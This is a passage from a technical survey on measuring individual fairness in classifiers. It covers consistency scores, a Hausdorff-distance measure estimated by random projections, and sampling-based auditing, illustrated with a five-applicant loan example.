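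Maity works out when such swaps are impossible. Maity defines a person's local separation margin as the distance to their nearest non-neighbour minus the distance to their furthest neighbour. If nobody's features move by more than ε, each distance changes by at most 2ε, because both people can move. The furthest neighbour can therefore get 2ε further away while the nearest non-neighbour gets 2ε closer. So if the margin is larger than 4ε, the person's neighbours stay the same, and so does their score if the predictions don't change.

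At the five applicants' original positions, C, D and E have the smallest margin, 0.10. If every position is off by less than 0.025, no one's list of nearest neighbours changes. In a dataset of a million people, the fifth and sixth nearest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so this guarantee covers very few people.

Maity proves that when a person's neighbours change, the effect on their score is at most proportional to the share of neighbours replaced. Replacing one neighbour can change a residual by up to 0.2 when there are five neighbours, but by no more than 0.01 when there are 100. A larger k therefore makes the score more stable, but it also means comparing people with others who are less like them.

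### A score for each person

In *Beyond Consistency*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) criticise consistency as a measure. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use it because it is simple, but they report two of the paper's concerns, that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals and that the result is sensitive to the choice of distance.

Waller and colleagues start with a score that Zhao and Ng describe and test: the share of a person's k nearest neighbours who receive the same yes-or-no verdict as that person. Differences can't cancel, because every neighbour whose verdict differs from the person's differs in the same direction. If the bank approves applicants with probabilities of 0.50 or more and k is 2, A and B score 0.5, C scores 0, and D and E score 1.

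The ordinary mean of these scores is 0.6. Waller and colleagues add two other summaries, both of which use a threshold δ:

- The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose own score is at least δ.
- Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the mean score, with every score below δ counted as zero.

Suppose that under one classifier everybody gets the same verdict as four of their five neighbours. Under another, three quarters of people get the same verdict as all five, and the rest match only one. The mean share of matching neighbours is 0.8 in both cases. With δ = 0.5, the Proportional Consistency Score is 1 for the first classifier and 0.75 for the second, and Balanced Conditioned Consistency is 0.8 and 0.75. Both scores are lower for the second classifier because a quarter of people get a different verdict from most of their neighbours. But because the scores use only verdicts,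 they can't distinguish a refused applicant with a probability of 0.49 from one with 0.05.

Zhao and Ng use probabilities and give closer neighbours more weight. Everyone within a distance τ of a person is a neighbour, with weight exp(−γd²), where d is their distance from the person and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and a person's score is the difference between their own prediction and the weighted average of their neighbours' predictions. In the main experiments τ is 5 and γ is 0.001, so the weights before scaling range only from 1 down to about 0.975, which makes the weighted average almost an ordinary one.

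The Lipschitz condition limits this score, although a low score does not guarantee that the condition holds. If every pair of neighbours satisfies the condition with a multiplier c, then each neighbour's prediction differs from the person's own by at most c × d, and therefore by at most cτ. The same limit applies to a weighted average of the neighbours' predictions, so no residual can exceed cτ.

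A person's residual can be small even when pairs of neighbours violate the condition, because differences in opposite directions cancel. In Zhao and Ng's example, someone with a prediction of 0.5 has two neighbours with predictions of 0 and 1, so the residual is zero although both neighbours differ by 0.5. Among the five applicants, with τ = 0.25 and nearly equal weights, A, B and C are one another's neighbours, and their residuals are about 0.12, 0.07 and 0.18. (Zhao and Ng count people among their own neighbours, which makes the residuals smaller.) All three are below 0.25, the limit that would apply if every pair of neighbours passed with a multiplier of 1, but two of the three pairs violate the condition. Zhao and Ng therefore also report the average absolute difference between neighbours, in which differences can't cancel.

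Their score often singles out different people from Waller and colleagues' score. With five neighbours on the Adult data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.15 to 0.29, where 1 means they rank everyone in the same order. On the COMPAS data, it was often close to zero. One person in the Adult data had the same verdict as all five nearest neighbours but a residual in the top 1 per cent. A bank that used such scores to decide whose application to review again would review different people depending on the score.

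New applicants can cancel a complaint based on a residual, just as they can cancel one based on unequal approval rates. If two more people apply at C's position and also get a probability of 0.50, they become C's two nearest neighbours, and C's residual in the AIF360 version drops from 0.275 to zero, even though B is no better off. Zhao and Ng suggest comparing each new applicant with a fixed reference population. This prevents later applications from changing the score, but somebody still has to choose the population.

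### People with no neighbours

With τ = 0.25, D and E each have no neighbours except themselves, so their residuals are zero, the same as for someone whose treatment matches that of a hundred similar people. Zhao and Ng point out that such a zero is not evidence of fairness and recommend reporting graph coverage, the share of people who have at least one other person within τ.

Coverage was above 98 per cent on Adult and COMPAS. On WHAS, a dataset of 481 heart attack patients, it was 75 per cent in one experiment and 73 per cent in another, so about a quarter of the test patients received a perfect score because they had no neighbours. The violation rate is the share of people whose residual exceeds a chosen tolerance, and Zhao and Ng therefore also calculate it for only the people who have neighbours. If 20 patients out of 100 exceed the tolerance and 25 are isolated, the rate is 20 per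 cent overall but about 27 per cent among those with neighbours. Isolated people are by definition unusual, and they may be the ones a classifier has learned least about. Taking the k nearest people guarantees that everyone has neighbours, but some of those neighbours may be as different from the person as C is from E.

A larger τ improves coverage but brings in less similar people. On the Adult data, Zhao and Ng tried thresholds that included 5 to 25 per cent of all pairs. As τ increased, the share of isolated people in the training data fell from 2.9 to 0.4 per cent, while the average residual on the test data rose from 0.15 to 0.22 in one version of their method.

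Even at the smallest of these thresholds, the roughly 27,900 people in the training data had almost 1,400 neighbours each, on average. If the threshold always includes 5 per cent of pairs, the program makes a twentieth of the comparisons in a full audit once it has found the neighbours, but doubling the number of people still quadruples the number of comparisons.

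## Estimating the distance between two groups with random projections

Consistency compares each person with several neighbours from the whole dataset. Bian and Luo (2024), in *Does Machine Bring in Extra Bias in Learning?*, looked instead for a single neighbour from a different group. Their measure, which they revised in 2026 and call "harmonic fairness via manifolds", splits people into two groups by a sensitive attribute. It asks how far apart the groups are, first with people's true outcomes and then with the classifier's predictions, and compares the two results. (A manifold is a curved surface that can have many dimensions. Bian and Luo picture each group as points on one, but the calculation needs only the points.)

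### The Hausdorff distance

Bian and Luo measure the gap between groups with the Hausdorff distance, which Felix Hausdorff introduced in 1914, according to *The Complexity of the Hausdorff Distance* (2021). To compute it, find each person's counterpart, the closest person in the other group. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance between any person and their counterpart:

The distance H(S₀, S₁) between groups S₀ and S₁ is the largest distance d(x, x′) from any member x of either group to the nearest member x′ of the other.

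Here d is the Euclidean distance over all features except the sensitive attributes, with the outcome added as one more feature. Two people with identical features and opposite outcomes are therefore 1 apart. If H is the result with true outcomes and H_f the result with predictions, the measure is

H_f / H − 1.

The value is positive if the classifier has moved the groups further apart than they were in the data, and negative if it has brought them closer together. If H is zero and H_f is not, the measure is infinite.

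### A score of zero for the five applicants

Let B and D be one group and A, C and E the other. Suppose D and E would repay a loan, the other three would not, and the bank approves everyone with a probability of 0.50 or more.

| Applicant | True outcome | Counterpart | Distance | Prediction | Counterpart | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | 0.10 | 0 | B | 0.10 |
| B | 0 | A or C | 0.10 | 0 | A | 0.10 |
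| C | 0 | B | 0.10 | 1 | D | 0.30 |
| D | 1 | E | 0.30 | 1 | C or E | 0.30 |
| E | 1 | D | 0.30 | 1 | D | 0.30 |

The largest distance is 0.30 in both cases, so the measure is 0. But the bank approves C and refuses B, who are only 0.10 apart, and C would not have repaid.

B's complaint doesn't affect the result because B needs only one counterpart with the same outcome, and A is available. The Lipschitz condition covers every similar person, but the minimum uses only the closest. C's row does change. Once the bank approves C, B is about 1.00 away, so C's counterpart becomes D, at 0.30. But D and E were already 0.30 apart, so a change that leaves C's distance at or below 0.30 doesn't affect the maximum.

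The measure also has a narrow range when people have many features. Let h be the Hausdorff distance computed without outcomes. Opposite outcomes add 1 to a squared distance, so H and H_f both lie between h and √(h² + 1), and the measure can't exceed √(h² + 1)/h − 1. For the five applicants, h is 0.30 and the limit is 2.48. A bank that approved only D would reach this limit, because D would have no approved counterpart. If h is 2, which is quite possible with dozens of features, the measure can only range from −0.11 to 0.12.

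Published values are indeed small. *Approximating Discrimination Within Models When Faced With Several Non-Binary Sensitive Attributes* (Bian, Luo and Xu, 2024) reports results for LightGBM, a program that learns decision trees. On the Income dataset and two COMPAS datasets, the averages over five runs lay between −0.041 and −0.004. For five of the six averages, the standard deviation was at least as large as the average's absolute value.

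In Bian and Luo's results for Ricci, a set of firefighters' promotion exam scores from a court case about racial discrimination, the classifier was right 99.6 per cent of the time, its selection rates for the two racial groups differed by 0.31, and the measure was zero. A classifier that copies its data almost perfectly adds almost nothing to any injustice already in the data. They designed the measure to isolate what the classifier adds, advise using other fairness measures with it, and say that a score of zero alone doesn't show that a model is fair. They also observed many zeros and negative values, and leave open how to interpret them.

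In another experiment they chose classifiers by a weighted sum of error rate and fairness, with 95 per cent of the weight on fairness. Using their measure for fairness gave the most accurate classifiers, but these scored relatively poorly on other fairness measures. They see the accuracy as an advantage of their measure. But the measure may hardly vary between classifiers, in which case the error rate would determine the choice.

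### ApproxDist, step by step

ApproxDist replaces most of the comparisons between the two groups with sorting:

1. Draw a random weight for the outcome and for each feature, and compute everyone's weighted sum. This is a random projection, which places people on a line.
2. Sort people by their position on the line.
3. For each person, take up to m₂ of the nearest members of the other group on each side. Compute their distances from the person using all the features, and keep the smallest.
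4. Take the largest of these smallest distances.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new weights, m₁ times in all, and return the smallest result.

Because the weights' absolute values add up to 1, a projection never puts two people further apart than they really are. Similar people therefore land close together, but dissimilar people sometimes can too. Bian and Luo prove that if one person is at distance r₁ from somebody and another is at a greater distance r₂, the chance that a random line puts the second person closer is at most r₁/√(r₁² + r₂²). This limit is about 10 per cent if the second person is ten times as far away as the first, and 45 per cent if they are twice as far.

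The table applies two lines to the bank's predictions, with m₂ = 1. The first line gives credit position and prediction a weight of 0.5 each. The second gives them weights of 0.8 and −0.2.

| Applicant | Place on first line | Smallest distance found | Place on second line | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
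| D | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The first line gives the exact answer, 0.30. On the second, C is at the left end, and the first member of the other group to its right is B. The program stops at B without reaching D, C's true counterpart, so this round returns 1.00. ApproxDist keeps the smaller result, 0.30.

No round can return a distance that is too small. Someone's nearest counterpart among a few people can't be closer than their nearest counterpart in the whole group, so each distance in step 3 is either right or too large, and so is the largest of them. The program therefore keeps the smallest result instead of averaging the rounds.

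ApproxDist could get a better estimate from the same comparisons. Weights of 0.7 and −0.3 give a third line, on which the program misses the counterparts of A and E and returns 1.22. From the second and third lines alone, ApproxDist would return 1.00. But the program found the right distance for everyone except C on the second line, and for C on the third. If it kept each person's smallest distance across all rounds and took the maximum only at the end, it would return 0.30. This result can't be too small either, and it is never worse than ApproxDist's. The change matters most in large datasets, where every round is likely to miss somebody's counterpart.

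### From n² to n log n

Comparing the two groups directly requires computing n₀ × n₁ distances, a number that grows with n². In one round of ApproxDist, the projection takes work proportional to n, sorting takes about n log n steps, and the comparisons require at most 2m₂ distances per person. All the rounds together take about m₁ × n × (log n + 2m₂) steps, which is O(n log n) when m₁ and m₂ are fixed.

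Bian and Luo set m₁ to 25, which they say they picked arbitrarily, and m₂ to 2 log₁₀ n, rounded up. The table gives the resulting number of distances for each of their five datasets, split by its first sensitive attribute. PPR and PPVR are the COMPAS records on reoffending and violent reoffending.

| Dataset | People | Distances, direct method | Distances, ApproxDist (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
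| Ricci | 118 | 3,400 | 29,500 |
| Credit | 1,000 | 213,900 | 300,000 |
| PPVR | 4,010 | 2,655,801 | 1,604,000 |
| PPR | 6,167 | 5,857,962 | 2,466,800 |
| Income | 30,162 | 109,670,657 | 13,572,900 |

On the two smallest datasets, ApproxDist can require more distances than the direct method. It starts to save work at about 1,400 people when the groups are equal in size, and at about 4,400 when the minority is a tenth of the people. On Income it computes an eighth as many distances as the direct method, which reduces the time from about three seconds to less than half a second at ten billion operations a second. With a million people in two equal groups and 100 features, the direct method would take about two hours and ApproxDist about 20 seconds.

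### Why the ratio can err either way

Each estimated distance can be too large but never too small. The measure can still be wrong in either direction, because it divides one estimate by another. It is too high if H_f is overestimated and too low if H is overestimated. In the bank's case, the correct value is 0. Suppose the bank uses a single line for each distance. With the first line for the true outcomes and the second for the predictions, the measure is 1.00/0.30 − 1, or about 2.33. With the third line for the true outcomes and the first for the predictions, it is 0.30/1.22 − 1, or about −0.75.

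Even much smaller errors, which would be acceptable when estimating the distance between groups, can give the measure the wrong sign. If each estimate may be up to 5 per cent too large, a measure whose true value is 0 can come out anywhere between −0.048 and 0.05, a range wider than the whole spread of LightGBM's published scores.

An auditor could detect this by also computing a lower limit for each distance. *ProHD* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that projecting two groups onto a line never increases the Hausdorff distance between them. The distance between the projected groups is therefore a lower limit, and it is quick to compute exactly because the people are already sorted. For the five applicants, projecting onto the credit scale gives a lower limit of 0.30. ApproxDist's upper limit is also 0.30, so the estimate is exact. If H lies between L and U, and H_f between L_f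 and U_f, the measure lies between L_f/U − 1 and U_f/L − 1.

With many features this interval is usually wide, because projecting onto a random line in 99 dimensions shrinks a typical distance to about a tenth of its length. Fu and colleagues therefore use the line through the two groups' centres and lines along the directions in which people vary most. Their program then keeps only the people near the ends of each line and computes the Hausdorff distance between those who remain. In tests on up to two million points, it ran 10 to 100 times faster than exact methods, with typical errors of a few per cent.

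They also state, incorrectly, that the result is never too large. Discarding people can remove someone's true counterpart, just as ApproxDist can miss one. Suppose one group is at (±10, 0) and (±9.9, 3), and another is at (±9.9, 0) and (±10, 3). Everyone has a counterpart 0.1 away, but if the program keeps only the outermost person at each end of each group, it returns 3. Their claim holds only for distances measured along the lines.

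### The probability guarantee

Bian and Luo prove a result about how often ApproxDist comes close to the true distance. They assume that people are spread evenly through the space of features. Let p be the number of features and V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in p dimensions. Let μ be the density of the data, expressed as the number of people in a ball whose radius is the true Hausdorff distance. The estimate is then at most α times the true distance with probability at least

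1 − [ (πμ / (m₂V)) × ((1 + n/μ)^(1/p) − α) ]^m₁.

The Income dataset has 99 features, including yes-or-no columns that encode categories such as occupation. The settings are m₁ = 25 and m₂ = 9. The formula divides by V, which is about 4.2 in three dimensions but about 10⁻³⁹ in 99. With μ = 1 and α = 1.05, the probability is at least one minus a number more than 900 digits long. This lower bound is negative, so any probability satisfies it.

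To choose m₁ and m₂, Bian and Luo use a simplified version of the formula that puts V and μ into a constant c. For Income, it gives a probability of at least about 1 − c × 10⁻²³, but c is about 10⁹⁸⁸, so this bound is far below zero and guarantees nothing. They also conclude that ApproxDist becomes more efficient as features are added, but in the full formula V shrinks so fast that the guarantee gets worse.

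The assumption of even spread creates a different problem because it is unrealistic. With μ = 1, it implies that everyone in the Income dataset is at most 1.11 times as far from a given person as that person's counterpart is, so a program that picked a counterpart at random would be within 11 per cent of the right answer. In reality, some people have near-duplicates in the other group and others have nobody similar.

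The proof also covers only the person whose distance to their counterpart is the Hausdorff distance. ApproxDist takes a maximum over everybody, so missing anyone else's counterpart can also inflate the result.

A simpler calculation gives a better idea of the risk. Suppose a member of a racial minority in the Income dataset has one counterpart in the majority group at distance 1, and the other 25,932 people in that group are all at distance 2, in unrelated directions. On a random line, about 30 per cent of those people land closer than the true counterpart, and the program checks at most 18 people. It finds the counterpart about once in 700 rounds, so it has about a 3 per cent chance of doing so in 25 rounds. Otherwise it records a distance of 2 for this person, rather than the correct 1.

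Bian and Luo concede that their assumption is strong and that, when it fails, the bound may be "loose or even vacuous". They argue that the algorithm can still work well because real data forms clusters. This is plausible, since many people in a cluster are nearly as close as the true counterpart, and finding any of them is enough. But the argument is weakest for isolated people, and the Hausdorff distance depends on the most isolated person.

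Other algorithms have useful guarantees when there are few features. *Net and Prune* (2014) gives one that gets within a factor of 1 + ε of the true Hausdorff distance. Its running time is proportional to n on average, but also grows with 1/ε^p. For an error of 10 per cent, that is a factor of 100 with two features and 10⁹⁹ with 99. *Approximating the Directed Hausdorff Distance* (2025) has a similar guarantee, and the computation it requires also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a judge supplies the distances one at a time, finding the exact answer again requires a number of distances proportional to n², as Sheehy and Sheth (2022) note.

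### What the experiments found

The evidence for ApproxDist is therefore experimental. Bian and Luo trained several kinds of classifier on 80 per cent of each of the five datasets and computed the distances on the rest, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1. The estimates were close to the exact distances, and the relative error fell as the distance grew. Raising m₁ or m₂ made the estimates more accurate but slowed the computation. Even at low settings, the estimates correlated strongly with the exact values.

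A strong correlation is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because the datasets differ a good deal in size and number of features. Their distances therefore differ too, and an estimate can follow those differences while being several per cent too large each time. Bian and Luo plot the errors but give no table that would let a reader compare them with the size of the measure.

ApproxDist saved the most time on Income. On small datasets, Bian and Luo found direct computation quick enough to make the approximation "less necessary", which fits the counts above. Testing on a fifth of the data also makes ApproxDist look less useful than it would be on the full dataset. For a fifth of Income, direct computation requires about 4.4 million distances and ApproxDist requires up to 2.7 million, a saving of less than half.

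They also compared ApproxDist with EarlyBreak, an exact algorithm that Taha and Hanbury published in 2015. EarlyBreak stores the largest distance to a counterpart found so far. For each new person, it goes through the other group in random order and stops as soon as it finds anyone closer than that distance, because the new person can no longer raise the maximum. For example, once it has found that D's counterpart is 0.30 away, it can drop B after a single comparison with A.

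The Python library SciPy includes a version of EarlyBreak. In the worst case the algorithm still compares every pair, but according to SciPy's documentation this is unlikely, and the average running time is close to proportional to the number of people in the first group. For anyone writing their own version, Reddy, Gowers and Linke (2016), in *Directed Hausdorff Code*, note that one line of the published instructions is wrong because it doesn't allow for a search that stops before recording any distance.

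On the Income data, ApproxDist took less time than EarlyBreak under each of four ways of preparing the features. An auditor might still prefer EarlyBreak. It makes no approximation error, so the measure's sign and size are not in doubt, and at this scale even the direct method should take only seconds. ApproxDist becomes attractive when a program has to recompute the distance many times, or when the data covers hundreds of thousands of people. None of the five datasets is large enough to test it at that scale.

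### Several sensitive attributes

The original measure handles one sensitive attribute with two values. Bian, Luo and Xu extend it to attributes with more than two values, such as race. They compare each racial group with everyone outside it, so a person's counterpart is the closest person of any other race. The maximum version takes the largest of these distances, as before, and the average version takes their mean over all people. When there are several sensitive attributes, they take either the largest or the mean of the results for each attribute. They also use the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances instead of the ratio minus 1, which is still zero when the distances are equal.

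For the five applicants, the average version reflects a change that the maximum version does not. The distances in the first table average 0.18 with true outcomes and 0.22 with predictions, because C's counterpart is further away with predictions. The logarithm of 0.22/0.18 is 0.087 in base 10, the base that the published figures imply. The average version still doesn't reflect B's complaint, because B's distance remains 0.10.

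The average version is also more stable than the maximum version. On the Income data, the maximum version for sex was −0.0033 with a standard deviation of 0.0071, so its sign was uncertain. The average version was −0.0073 with a standard deviation of 0.0007. Bian and colleagues altered people's sensitive attributes and recorded how much each classifier's performance changed. The average version usually correlated better with these changes than the maximum version did.

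A program called ExtendDist estimates the new distances by running ApproxDist once for each attribute. The revised ApproxDist draws two lines at right angles in each round and keeps the smaller result. This doubled the number of projections without a clear benefit. With two-valued attributes, the older version's estimates correlated slightly better with the exact distances, and it was often faster.

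Bian and colleagues report that running time rises sharply when an attribute has many values. They cite the COMPAS datasets, which have six racial groups and sometimes took as long as Income, which has five groups and many more people. The number of features seems a more likely explanation. After preparation, PPR has 401 columns and Income has 98, so each distance in PPR takes about four times as much work, and the two tables contain similar amounts of data (about 2.5 million and 3.0 million entries).

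ExtendDist treats race and sex separately. A black woman's counterpart is the closest person who isn't black in one calculation and the closest man in the other. An auditor who suspects discrimination against black women in particular would have to create a combined attribute with a value for each pairing of race and sex. Some of these groups may be very small, and their members would largely determine the result of the maximum version if they have no close counterparts.

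## Checking a random sample of pairs

An auditor who only needs the share of violating pairs can estimate it from a random sample, much as a pollster estimates support for a party. The program draws two people at random, checks whether they violate the Lipschitz condition, and repeats this m times. The share of violations among the m pairs is the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, guarantees that the estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if

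m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, m is about 18,400 pairs. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula, so the same sample size works for the Income dataset and for a dataset of a million people. A human judge who takes ten seconds per pair would need about 51 hours to judge the whole sample.

Reducing the error to 0.001 requires 1.84 million pairs. Checking more classifiers requires far fewer additional pairs, because they can all be scored on the same sample. For a bank with 50 candidate classifiers, about 38,000 pairs are enough to estimate all 50 shares to within 0.01 at once.

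The formula also applies to the mean excess, because with total variation every pair's excess is between 0 and 1. It doesn't apply to the largest pair ratio, which may depend on a single pair that the sample will almost certainly miss.

### Drawing pairs or drawing people

The auditor could instead draw 193 people and compare them all with one another, which also gives about 18,500 pairs. This usually gives a less accurate estimate for the same number of comparisons. Suppose one person in a hundred violates the condition with everybody else, so that about 2 per cent of pairs are violations. A random group of 193 contains none of these people about one time in seven, and the auditor then finds no violations. An estimate from 18,400 separately drawn pairs would usually be within 0.2 percentage points of the true rate.

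Clémençon, Bellet and Colin (2015), in *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove a general result of this kind for programs that learn by minimising an average over pairs. If a program draws about n pairs at random from a dataset of n people, its error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), as fast as if it had used every pair. Using every pair doesn't improve this rate because the dataset is itself a sample from a larger population, and more comparisons can't remove the error that comes from who happens to be in it. If the program instead gets its n pairs by comparing everyone in a smaller group, the error shrinks only in proportion to √(log n / √n). For a million people, that error is about 32 times as large as with random pairs, ignoring constants.

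Drawing a random group of people and comparing every pair within it still makes sense when predictions take more computation than distances. A group of 193 people contains more than 18,400 pairs but needs only 193 predictions, while 18,400 pairs drawn separately can need nearly 37,000.

### Violations too rare to find

If a share p of pairs are violations, the probability that m random draws include none of them is (1 − p)^m. The auditor needs about 3/p draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. The table shows the results for 30,162 people, the size of the Income dataset.

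| Who is in violation | Violating pairs | Draws needed to see one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of all pairs | 4,548,580 | about 300 |
| One person, with everybody else | 30,161 | about 45,000 |
| Every person, with one partner each | 15,081 | about 90,000 |
| One person, with ten near neighbours | 10 | about 136 million |

In the last case, the standard sample of 18,400 pairs has about one chance in 2,500 of including a violation. Comparing every pair takes just over three times as many comparisons as the 136 million draws and is certain to find all ten violations. The number of draws needed again depends on n. If the same ten violating pairs were in a dataset of a million people, the auditor would need 150 billion draws.

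The case with one partner each is more troubling, because everybody in the dataset belongs to a violating pair. Making the classifier fair would require changing the outcomes of at least half of them. Yet only 0.003 per cent of pairs are violations, and a sample of 18,400 pairs would more likely than not contain none. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions* (2023) uses hidden partners of this kind to prove that a tester can't reliably tell such a classifier from a fair one if it has no information about how people are distributed and uses too few samples and queries.

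### Drawing similar pairs more often

When violations are rare, one remedy is to sample similar pairs more often and correct the estimate for this afterwards. *Similarity Join Size Estimation using Locality Sensitive Hashing* (Lee, Ng and Shim, 2011) addresses the same problem in estimating how many pairs of records in a database are alike. In DBLP, a collection of about 800,000 publication records, fewer than one pair in ten million had a cosine similarity above 0.9. But among pairs that locality-sensitive hashing gave the same code, 4 per cent did.

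Their method draws one sample from the pairs that share a code and another from the pairs that don't, then weights each result by the number of pairs in its group. The program can calculate these numbers from how many people have each code, without listing any pairs. Suppose one pair in a thousand in the Income dataset shared a code, and those pairs included nine of the ten violations in the table's last row. About 152,000 draws from those pairs would then be enough to find a violation, instead of 136 million.

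This requires a distance that a program can compute and a hashing method that works with it. Such methods exist for cosine similarity and several other common measures, but not for a judge's opinions about who is similar. The auditor also has to guess how similar the people in violating pairs are. In DBLP, 86 per cent of the pairs with similarity above 0.9 shared a code, but only 0.3 per cent of the pairs with similarity above 0.5 did.

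*Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) offers another approach, for people described by yes-or-no features. If the distance between two people is the number of features on which they differ, checking every pair that differs on one feature is enough to rule out violations, just as checking neighbours was on the credit scale. The tester samples these pairs in proportion to how common the two people's combinations of features are. This requires knowing how often each feature occurs and assuming that the features are independent of one another, though income and occupation, for instance, are not.

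### Allowing a small share of violations

The theory built on sampling accepts that rare violations will go unnoticed and makes this part of the definition. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, call a classifier (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if

Pr[D(M(x), M(x′)) > d(x, x′) + γ] ≤ α,

where x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population. ("Metric" is their word for the similarity distance.) Here α is the share of violating pairs they tolerate, and γ is some slack in the condition. When both are zero and everyone has some chance of being drawn, this is the Lipschitz condition again. Among the ten pairs of loan applicants, only B–C is still a violation when γ = 0.10, so the bank would then pass with α = 0.1.

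Rothblum and Yona wanted a guarantee that carries over from the people in a training set to the population they came from. The strict condition doesn't carry over, because a classifier can treat everyone in the training set fairly and still discriminate against a small group missing from it. The share of violations does carry over, but proving this is harder because pairs with a person in common aren't independent. Rothblum and Yona therefore split the sample into pairs with no one in common, which are independent, so standard inequalities apply. The 30,162 people in Income form 15,081 such pairs, enough to estimate the population's share of violations to within about 0.011 with 95 per cent confidence, provided the classifier was chosen in advance.

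A classifier learned from the same people needs a stronger result, because training may have picked a classifier that looks fair only on those people. The proof has to cover every classifier that training could have chosen. Its bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of that set of classifiers, a measure of how well they can fit random noise. The proof also replaces the abrupt step from "no violation" to "violation" with a slope, which adds some slack.

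The constants in this theorem are so large that, with additional slack of 0.1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes about 6.3 billion people, even without the complexity term. The theorem shows that the sample size needed to learn fairness grows at a reasonable rate, but a bank shouldn't use it to choose a sample size. The bank can instead test the finished classifier on about 37,000 people whom the training program never saw, because Hoeffding's formula then applies directly.

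### What becomes possible to learn

By requiring only approximate fairness, Rothblum and Yona obtain learning algorithms for linear and logistic predictors that run in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities involved. Linear predictors compute the probability of approval from a weighted sum of features. Logistic predictors pass that sum through an S-shaped curve, so they can come closer to a sharp cut-off. However, the running time for logistic predictors grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve, so that algorithm is practical only for gentle curves.

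Both algorithms limit the mean excess instead of the number of violations, because a limit on the number isn't convex. If the mean excess is at most α × γ, at most a share α of pairs can exceed their limit by more than γ, because otherwise those pairs alone would push the mean above α × γ. For α = 0.05 and γ = 0.10, the mean excess can be at most 0.005. This stricter condition reduces accuracy somewhat. The definition allows 5 per cent of pairs to be in violation, with slack of 0.10, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best classifier with at most 0.5 per cent in violation and no slack.

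Under the strict condition, even an easy learning problem can become intractable. Rothblum and Yona construct two similarity distances. Under the first, every two people are at distance 1, so every classifier satisfies the condition. Under the second, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance zero whose true outcome is the opposite. A strictly fair classifier has to treat the two alike, so it does no better than guessing. Much of cryptography depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they exist, no polynomial-time program can tell the two distances apart, so one that must never break the condition has to guess under both, even though a simple and perfectly accurate classifier is fair under the first.

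Rothblum and Yona describe these distances as "arguably contrived", and a regulator's distance would probably be easier to work with. But the example also shows how much unfairness the relaxed definition allows. Pairs of counterparts are a tiny share of all pairs, so the accurate classifier counts as approximately fair under both distances, even though under the distance with counterparts it gives every person the opposite outcome to somebody at distance zero.

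### Who loses protection

Approximate metric-fairness doesn't guarantee fair treatment for any particular person. With α = 0.01 and 30,162 people, a classifier could satisfy this definition and still treat each person differently from the 300 people most similar to them, or treat 150 people unfairly compared with everyone else.

Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that this is a problem in some settings. They defend the definition because it protects every group that isn't too small, without anyone having to list the groups in advance. They prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, no more than a share α₁ of people can be in violation with more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.01, at most a tenth of people can be in violation with more than a tenth of the population.

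This defence works only if the members of a mistreated group have many similar people outside it. Suppose a minority makes up a tenth of the population, and each member is treated worse than the 1 per cent of the population most similar to them, all of whom are outside the minority. Only 0.2 per cent of pairs are then violations, so the classifier passes with α = 0.01 even though it treats every member of the minority unfairly. An auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a much smaller α or by calculating the share of violations among similar pairs only, but both require larger samples.

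### Similar groups treated alike on average

Rothblum and Yona assume that the learning program knows the similarity distance for every pair. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume only that a panel of experts can give distances for a random sample of pairs. The answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average, and the distance can have any form. Their standard, metric multifairness, uses a collection of "comparisons", each of which is a set of pairs. For every set S in the collection, it requires

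average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where f is the prediction and τ is a small tolerance.

The result depends heavily on the collection. If each set holds a single pair, the requirement is the Lipschitz condition with slack τ. If the collection is one set of all ten pairs of loan applicants, the average gap in approval probability is 0.30 and the average distance is 0.40, so the bank passes because pairs it treats more alike than necessary offset B–C. If the collection also includes the set A–B, A–C and B–C, the average gap for that set is 0.20 and the average distance is about 0.13, so the bank fails unless τ is at least 0.07.

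Sets based only on race or sex give weak protection. Kim and colleagues describe two populations, one with better credit on average. The average distance between them is large, so a lender can favour everyone in the first population, including its unqualified members, over the qualified members of the second. They therefore recommend a rich collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can define from people's features. If one of these sets contains mostly similar pairs, the condition on the average also limits how differently most of those pairs can be treated. For example, if the average distance in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, at least three quarters of its pairs satisfy the Lipschitz condition with slack 0.20.

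The number of answers the experts must give is proportional, apart from smaller factors, to

log(|C|/δ) / (qτ²),

where |C| is the number of sets, δ is the probability of failure and q is the smallest share of sampled pairs that any set may contain. Suppose each person has 20 yes-or-no features, and the collection contains every set defined by three conditions on the features of the two people. That makes 79,040 sets. With q and τ both 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 14,000 answers before constants, however many people there are. Halving q and τ multiplies this by eight, but squaring the number of sets doesn't even double it.

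The learning algorithm repeats a simple check:

1. Use the experts' answers to estimate how far each set's average gap exceeds its average distance.
2. If any set is over by more than four fifths of τ, adjust the classifier's weights to shrink the gap for that set.
3. If none is, adjust the weights to make the predictions more accurate.
4. At the end, average the weights from all the rounds in which no set was over the limit.

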